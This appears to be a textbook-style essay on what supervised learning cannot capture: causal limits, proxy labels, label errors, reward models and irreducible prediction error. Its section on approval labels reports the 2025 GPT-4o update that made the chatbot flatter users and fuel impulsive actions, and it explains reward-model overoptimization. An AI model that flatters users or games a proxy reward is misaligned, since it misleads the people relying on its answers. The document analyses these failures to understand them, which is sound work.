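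Another program in the project, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors saw these patients as being in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

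Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 30% die at home. A model trained on the records of a hospital that gives them intensive care correctly predicts a 5% death rate. The hospital takes this as a sign of low risk and sends new patients home, where 30% of them die. The prediction was right only while patients received intensive care. Sending them home changed the relation between the input and the label, so the hospital's decision caused a distribution shift. The usual test set could not have revealed the danger, because the patients in it had received intensive care too.

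Whether such a model is correct therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes that the pneumonia model works well for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care. Doctors deciding on treatment need to know the risk if they withhold that care.

The project chose logistic regression over the more accurate neural networks. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but its developers could see the weight and change it. They also knew of ways to fix this in the networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks had learned other patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually good care, and a network might have learned to send them home.

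Caruana and colleagues later trained an accurate but readable model using the records of 14,199 patients. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A readable model lets doctors find suspicious patterns, but they still need medical knowledge to decide which are misleading. Settling the matter with data would require sending patients with asthma home to see how many die, which would be unethical. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) studies the general problem and derives a limit on how far health records can separate patients' biology from the care they received.

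### One table, two conclusions

The same difficulty arises when people use past records to choose a treatment. In this invented example, 1,000 patients received a treatment and 1,000 did not:

| Group | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Severe cases | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

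Treated patients died more often than untreated patients overall, but less often within each severity group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because doctors gave the treatment mostly to severely ill patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Comparing patients within each group is fairer, and it shows that the treatment helps.

Sometimes the overall comparison is fairer than the comparison within groups. Suppose the table has the same numbers, but the groups are patients with low and high blood pressure a week after treatment, and doctors tossed a coin to choose whom to treat. The treated and untreated patients were then alike at the start, so the bottom row is the fair comparison. The treatment kills people by raising the blood pressure of most who take it, and comparing patients within each group hides this harm.

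A model fitted to either set of records would learn the same probabilities, because the numbers are identical. But doctors should use the treatment in the first case and avoid it in the second, because the numbers came about in different ways that the table does not show.

### Pearl's argument

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has made this into a general argument about machine learning, set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, an interview with Pearl, illustrates them with smoking:

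1. Association: how long do people who smoke heavily tend to live?
2. Intervention: how long would someone live if we made them smoke five packs a day?
3. Counterfactual: would this alert 80-year-old smoker be just as alert if they had never smoked?

Ordinary classification and regression estimate P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X occurs. This differs from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. For example, a low barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one.

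Pearl claims that we cannot answer questions at one level using only data from a lower level. More of that data only makes the estimates of P(Y | X) more precise. With a billion patients instead of 2,000, the treatment table would still fit both stories equally well.

Later work turned the claim into a theorem. As summarised in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), perfect answers to every observational question are almost never enough to answer every interventional one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, for one family of systems, the information still missing after unlimited observations grows with the square of the number of variables. These results concern the worst case or all questions together, and some particular effects may be much easier to find.

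### Training on interventions

The most direct response to the limit Pearl describes is to collect different data. If doctors decide by coin toss who gets a treatment, an ordinary regression on the results estimates the treatment's effect. The limit therefore comes from the data, not the fitting method.

Reinforcement learning also produces such data, because the model acts and observes the results. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by Mackenzie (2023), Pearl placed it at level "one and three-fourths". In his view, a program that has tried two chess moves learns which is better, but can infer nothing about a third, or about the effect of combining two actions it has tried only separately. This seems too strong for neural networks, since a value function routinely scores moves the program has never tried. But its scores rely on the new moves resembling old ones, which experience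 with the old moves alone does not guarantee.

A model that learns to predict text isn't limited to passive observations of the world, because text is full of reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had forced a reconsideration of the argument for this reason. After some prompting, the chatbot had correctly answered a counterfactual question about a firing squad. In the later interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl said language models don't violate the hierarchy, because they take in causal knowledge that people have already worked out.

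This reply shows that Pearl's theorem does not rule out causal knowledge in language models. It doesn't show that what they learn is true, since they can also learn the mistakes in their training text. Nor does it show that they could discover causes from raw measurements. Pearl proposes such discovery as the real test and doubts that language models would pass it without human writing to draw on. But if the model can run its own experiments during the test, the theorem gives no reason to expect failure, because the model would then have interventional data.

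### Stating causal assumptions

When experiments are impossible, people can supply the missing information as an assumption. In the first version of the treatment table, suppose that severity is the only thing that influenced both who got treated and who died. The death rate if everyone received the treatment is then

P(death | do(treatment)) = P(death | treatment, mild) × P(mild) + P(death | treatment, severe) × P(severe)

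Half of the 2,000 patients had mild cases, so the death rate if everyone were treated would be 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 11%. The same calculation without treatment gives 17%. Treating everyone would therefore prevent 6 deaths per 100 patients, although the raw totals made the treatment look harmful.

Regression is still useful here. With dozens of patient characteristics instead of two groups, some combinations occur only a few times, and estimating their death rates is an ordinary prediction problem. The assumption determines which predictions to combine and how.

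The answer is reliable only if the assumption is true. If richer patients were more likely to get the treatment and more likely to survive for other reasons, the 11% would be too low. Data can sometimes contradict a causal model but, as Pearl acknowledged to Mackenzie, can never prove one correct.

### What adaptable agents must have learned

A third reply is based on a system's performance rather than its data. Richens and Everitt proved that a system that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training.

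Their theorem considers an agent that is told about a change and then chooses well without retraining. The changes are interventions, such as setting a variable to a fixed value in every case or in a random share of cases. The agent's regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible. If its regret is zero for every such change, its decisions reveal the complete network of causes behind the outcomes it is judged on. If its regret is small, they reveal an approximation of that network.

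The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor prescribes a preventive drug whenever the risk of a disease exceeds 20%, and the disease never occurs without exposure to a certain mould. Someone asks what the doctor would do if a random share of patients had been exposed, without saying which ones. If the doctor starts prescribing when the share reaches 50%, these decisions imply that exposure causes the disease in 40% of people, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The answers to enough questions of this kind, about enough variables, make it possible to reconstruct the whole causal model.

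The theorem applies to decisions that do not alter the environment, which include classification and regression. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions. The theorem requires a system to make good decisions under a very large set of changes, and it does not show that any existing model can do this. A system that copes with only a few changes may have learned only part of the causal structure.

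The theorem is consistent with Pearl's result. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. Together, the two results mean that a model trained only on observations usually can't adapt to every intervention, and that any model that does adapt must have got causal information from a source such as experiments, text or built-in assumptions.

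*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about new goals in an unchanged environment. An agent that can reliably achieve goals with many steps must contain a model that predicts what each action will do. If the agent always does as well as possible, an observer can recover a 50% transition probability to within 10 percentage points when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and to within 5 points at 201 steps. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of one action need no such model.

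The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment. It shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, if air pressure and a barometer's reading always change together, an agent could plan well without knowing which causes the other. If someone started moving the needle by hand, the agent would need to know that the pressure causes the reading.

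## What does a model learn when the label is only a stand-in for what people want?

Training rewards a model for matching the label, which is often only a stand-in for what someone wants to know. A hospital wants to know who needs care, but its records show who received it. Similarly, a chatbot company that wants helpful answers has data on which answers people liked. Where the label differs from what people want to know, a model that predicts the label perfectly still gives them the wrong answer. A test set can't reveal this error because its labels have the same fault, so a model can pass a fair test on cases from the right source and still fail the people who use it.

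### Health-care costs as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, a widely used commercial product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

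The algorithm performed ordinary regression. Its input was a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost was a defensible choice, since the programme aimed partly to save money and insurers record costs carefully. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

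The algorithm treated both groups alike when judged by its label, which was cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below a white patient who is just as ill. Leaving race out of the input didn't prevent this, because the label was cost, which already included the gap in spending.

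To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so a better label alone might not raise the share as much.

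Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

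The share of Black patients was almost twice as high with the last label as with the first. Any of the three labels might still have seemed a fair choice, because each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. Doctors' judgement changed the share much less than the choice of label did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores.

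The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined cost with health, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes, and the harm they do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose annotators label a random 10% of cat photographs "dog". The loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, so the model still picks the right category. But if annotators label every lynx "cat", the model learns to do the same, and testing won't reveal the error if the test labels contain the same mistake.

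In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Software flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and online workers then checked flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and for ImageNet at least 6% were.

These figures are minimums because nobody checked the examples the software didn't flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers often use as a test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper"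 showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Better models can reproduce such mistakes more often. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled images, larger networks agreed with the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected label less often. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, describes an extreme case. Nobody had specified the boundaries between the collection's categories, so the same mistakes recur throughout the training and test data. A model trained on this data gives the wrong labels high probabilities, so software that looks for improbable labels can't find the errors.

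Wrong labels can also make models seem less capable than they are. Designers of hard tests often keep the examples that current models get wrong, but if the label is wrong, a right answer counts as a failure. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled photographs of one kind of object in which no model had found the right answer, which is what the designer of a hard test wants.

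Careful selection by people seems to prevent much of this. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked out clear photographs from those the models had failed on. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

### Annotators who disagree

On other examples, the annotators disagree because the question has no single right answer. If a data set records only the majority view, the model learns to predict the outcome of the vote, as with the doctors and the skin lesions.

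Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tested how much information this discards by training small classifiers either on the majority's answer or on the full split of votes, so that a 60–40 split became a label of 0.6 and 0.4. The three data sets covered ambiguous photographs, the politeness of requests, and whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the full split reduced the distance between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' actual split by 13% to 32%, depending on the data set. Accuracy stayed about the same on the first two data sets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third.

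Training on annotators' votes instead of the majority label may help most with borderline cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave something unsaid. Annotators often disagreed about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label them as not being arguments of this kind. A model trained on the majority label found 60.8% of the implicit cases, and one trained on the votes found 70.6%. The two models also used different training objectives, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement.

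### Approval as a label

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It learns whatever predicts those choices, which can include an answer's length, its tone and whether it agrees with the reader. Suppose raters have no time to check facts and choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one 60% of the time. With unlimited data, the reward model will score the false answer about 0.4 higher, because the formula converts a gap of that size into a 60% chance of being chosen.

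Raters also differ in what they like. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections where several people judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as style or an unclear request. For example, raters disagreed over two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53.

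Standard reward models scored the winning answer higher by a similar margin whether or not people had agreed on it, even when the training data included every vote. A chatbot trained on these scores can get as much reward for an answer that pleases one side of a dispute as for one that everyone prefers.

OpenAI ran into the problem with using approval as a label in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update led GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

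The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. That judgment was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, much as the hospital's cost records could only be used to confirm a prediction of cost.

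OpenAI later called the decision wrong. It said it would test for flattery and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Even a reward model that is right about most answers becomes less reliable when developers optimise hard against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models were trained on most of those labels. As the researchers optimised a chatbot's answers for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

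The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. (It is the square root of a quantity called KL divergence, and for best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

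| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,026 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The peak is at d = α/2β. Beyond it, choosing from more answers gives worse results, and the best of 22,026 answers is hardly better than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this version also fits methods that train a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

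Luck explains part of the gap between the two scores, as it did for the best of a hundred coin-flipping models. The answer with the highest proxy score is likely to be one the proxy overrates. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, are independent of the gold scores and vary just as much, only half of the apparent gain is real. This effect alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The fall in the gold scores probably also reflects a distribution shift, since optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

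Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit that developers set on d². If K is well below log M, the chatbot isn't using all the information in the comparisons. If K is well above it, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

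Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons help only a little. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 would take a trillion. Both sets of experiments also treat the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they measure how poorly a proxy copies those preferences but not how poor the preferences themselves are. If raters like flattery, a reward model that copies their preferences more exactly will reward flattery more reliably.

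### Remedies and their limits

The health-care case shows that a better label can remove most of a bias without any change to the training method. But someone has to notice that the label differs from what people want, and know the subject well enough to choose a better one. Health has no single measure, and a count of chronic conditions leaves out how severe they are.

Relabelling is also hard to finish. Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising them as the annotators met new cases, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. When the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed on difficult images, the annotators ended up accepting the model's answer about half the time, so neither was reliable alone.

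Collecting several labels for each example shows where annotators disagree, and reward models can use that information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for an answer instead of one number, and these models were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. The extra labels cost money, although Singh and colleagues found benefits with about seven annotators per example. Extra labels don't help when the annotators share a mistake, since ten people who can't tell the two snakes apart may all choose the wrong one.

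Developers can avoid relying on human approval by training a model on outcomes that can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests. But tests are also only a stand-in for what people want. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Some tests check for details that are not in the instructions, so correct programs fail. Others check too little, so incomplete programs pass. If developers used such tests as rewards, they would penalise a model for some correct programs and reward it for some incomplete ones.

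Problems with a definite final answer have similar flaws. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases they reviewed were real errors by the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Part of that rise may be because the reviewers kept only 116 of the original 202 questions.

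Experts can correct an answer key when the questions have definite answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. No automatic check can reliably distinguish good advice from advice that merely pleases the user.

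## Which questions can no amount of such training answer?

Better labels and more examples can't eliminate all error if the input doesn't determine the answer. When two cases have identical inputs but different outcomes, a model has to give both the same prediction, so it must get at least one wrong. Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the error that remains even with the best possible rule.

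Suppose a model is given only people's ages, and 30% of 32-year-olds will have a child within three years. The best yes-or-no rule is to predict "no" for all of them, which is wrong 30% of the time. The best probability to predict is 0.3, which has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. A million more examples would confirm the 30% figure but would not lower either error.

A better input can reduce this error. Suppose half of these people say they want a child soon, and 50% of them have one, compared with 10% of the others. A model that knows what they said can predict 0.5 or 0.1, and its average squared error falls to 0.17. Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. For this reason, *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to dividing error into fixed reducible and irreducible parts, since research keeps removing different kinds of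 error at different speeds. Some error will remain after any research, because it depends on chance events that happen after the prediction.

Researchers often measure this kind of improvement with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than predicting the mean has an R² of 0. In the example, R² is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19.

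### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, 160 teams competed to predict how the lives of American families would turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children themselves, and had visited homes to test the children and observe their surroundings.

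The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 11% smaller than if the model had predicted the mean for everyone. At 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

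The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. This suggests that another method would not have done much better with the same data, but it doesn't show that the remaining error was due to chance. The teams had about six times as many variables as families to train on, so accidental patterns could easily have hidden real ones.

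Researchers interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) to find out what the data had missed. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, Ian Lundberg, who worked on both studies, gave an example of irreducible error: a parent may die during the child's teenage years, which no method could foresee from the family's income. The article distinguishes this from learning error, in which an algorithm fails to learn a pattern that exists.

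Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable, the elaborate procedure was typically little better than a very simple one. The researchers used standard methods and only half of the families, keeping the rest for a final check, so their result is weak evidence about larger data sets or newer models.

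### Bigger records and language models

Some newer systems treat a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of tokens. One of them, life2vec, was trained on the records of six million Danes and found patterns that helped predict deaths. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes each event in words and fine-tunes a pretrained language model on these descriptions. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) uses a similar approach to predict who will move house.

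*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that compared such models with older methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They trained some models on government records of about 4 million people and others on a survey of 987 people that included questions about their values, relationships and plans.

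| Best model trained on | Births it predicted | Predicted births that happened | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

F1 combines the two percentages into one score with a maximum of 1. Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method. On the government records, a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57.

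The survey model did better with a tiny fraction of the data. Births were more common among the survey's participants, which raises F1, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after the researchers corrected for this. It also had a lower squared error when both models made predictions for the same people. Its main advantage was probably the data on whether people intended to have a child. Their answers to that question alone gave an F1 of 0.64, and two of the survey models did much worse without them. Government records on more people would not have made up for the lack of this information, since the gains from extra training data became marginal after about 100,000 people.

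Some of the remaining error comes from the biology of reproduction. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months. The chance that they don't is 0.95²⁷, so about 25% of such couples will have no baby in time, however much they want one.

Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and this kind of luck mattered. Even a model given everything except the luck could reach an F1 of only about 0.94 on the survey task if 1% of births resulted from failed contraception, and 0.86 if 17% did. The best real model scored 0.76, so luck in conception and pregnancy can't explain all of its errors. The true maximum score could be lower than the simulation suggests, because the simulation leaves out other chance events, such as meeting a new partner. It could also be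 higher, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, and medical tests might reveal some of them.

### Using such predictions to decide about individuals

Governments already use predictive models in child protection and criminal justice. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that accurate predictions could help direct support to families at risk, but they argue that the competition's results should concern policymakers. They recommend checking whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose, whether it beats simpler models and human experts, and whether any improvement justifies the cost. Ideally, these checks would use the government's own records, which may be more or less informative than the study's data.

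Whether a model is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people it selects. Suppose a model with an R² of 0.19 divides families into two equally large groups, one with a 50% risk of serious trouble and the other with a 10% risk. An agency that offers extra help to 100 families from the first group will reach 50 that need it, compared with 30 if it chose families at random. If it instead took children away from those 100 families, it would break up 50 families that would have been fine. With an R² of 0.05, the groups might have risks of 40% and 20%, and both policies would do worse.

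Human experts also face irreducible error. A caseworker with only the same records can't foresee a parent's death either, although one who visits the family may learn things that aren't in the records. And even an accurate prediction of who will be evicted isn't enough to determine which kind of help would prevent it.

### Facts without a pattern

A birthday is hard to predict for a different reason. The date is already fixed and some people know it, but nothing else about a person reveals it, so training a model on a billion birthdays wouldn't help it guess a stranger's. Birthdays come close to meeting the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption, unlike most real tasks.

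For other questions, the input determines the answer, but finding it would take too much computation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, examples of other messages won't help.

A language model can avoid false answers to such questions by declining to answer, but pretraining pushes it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this using the imagined test described earlier, an equal mix of valid statements and errors. The valid statements come from the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and every possible error is equally likely to appear. The theorem is:

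err ≥ 2 × err_test − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_test is its error rate as a classifier on the test. V is the number of possible valid statements, and E is the number of possible errors. The model counts as classifying a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all statements above this threshold with their share of the training text.

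The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. The first is calling a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model calls one valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and so generates it at least twice as often as it appears on the test. The model's rate of false output is therefore at least twice its rate of this kind of mistake.

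The second kind of mistake is calling a valid statement an error. Suppose statements below the threshold make up a share b of the training text. They are all valid, and valid statements make up half the test, so these mistakes have a rate of b/2. By the definition of δ, statements below the threshold make up at least b − δ of the model's output. At most V of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements below the threshold account for no more than V/E of the output. The other statements below the threshold, which make up at least b − δ − V/E of the output, are false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

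For example, suppose the text consists of birthday statements about 1,000 equally prominent people, and the model has learned 800 of the dates. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. On the test, the model correctly rejects every false statement but also rejects 200 of the 1,000 true ones, so its error rate is 10%. V/E is 1,000/364,000, or about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the 800 learned dates make up 80% of both the text and the model's output. The theorem implies that at least 19.7% of the output must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, since the model guesses on 20% of its statements and one guess in 365 is right.

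Minimizing cross-entropy keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold 85% of its probability when they made up only 80% of the text, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss in this direction equals δ, so δ is zero when the loss is at a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

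### Facts that appear once

A second theorem covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. It estimates the share of false answers using only the training text, based on how many of these facts the text mentions exactly once.

To see why, suppose ten birthday statements include eight about Einstein and one each about two strangers. If you set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because only the two strangers are mentioned once. The share of statements about people mentioned only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. This is called the Good-Turing estimate, and it is based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

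Training gives the model no information about the true date for a person who wasn't in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this in a supplementary proof, which treats the true dates for such people as if they were chosen after training. Suppose the model would classify 40% of the possible dates for a person as valid. It then rejects the true date 60% of the time and accepts a random false one 40% of the time. True and false dates are equally common on the test, so its error rate is 50%. The error rate would be the same whatever percentage of dates the model classified as valid.

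If 20% of the birthday statements appear once, about 20% of new statements will be about unfamiliar people. The model's error rate on the test is then at least about half of that, or 10%. By the first theorem, about 20% of its answers must be false. With 99% confidence, the exact bound is:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact mentioned only once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the corrections reduce the 20% to about 18%. With a million examples, they reduce it to under 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data to be accurate.

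The bound is close to the best possible, because a model that memorised every date in its training text and guessed the rest at random would have an error rate of about s. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the relationship.

The rule explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training text mentions them many times. But most publications are also mentioned more than once, so the rule doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

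### Answering "I don't know"

A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. In the example with 1,000 people, it could say "I don't know" for the 200 unfamiliar ones. Its output would contain no errors, but "I don't know" would make up 20% of it and none of the training text. That makes δ 20%, so the theorem no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Training after pretraining could teach a language model to decline too.

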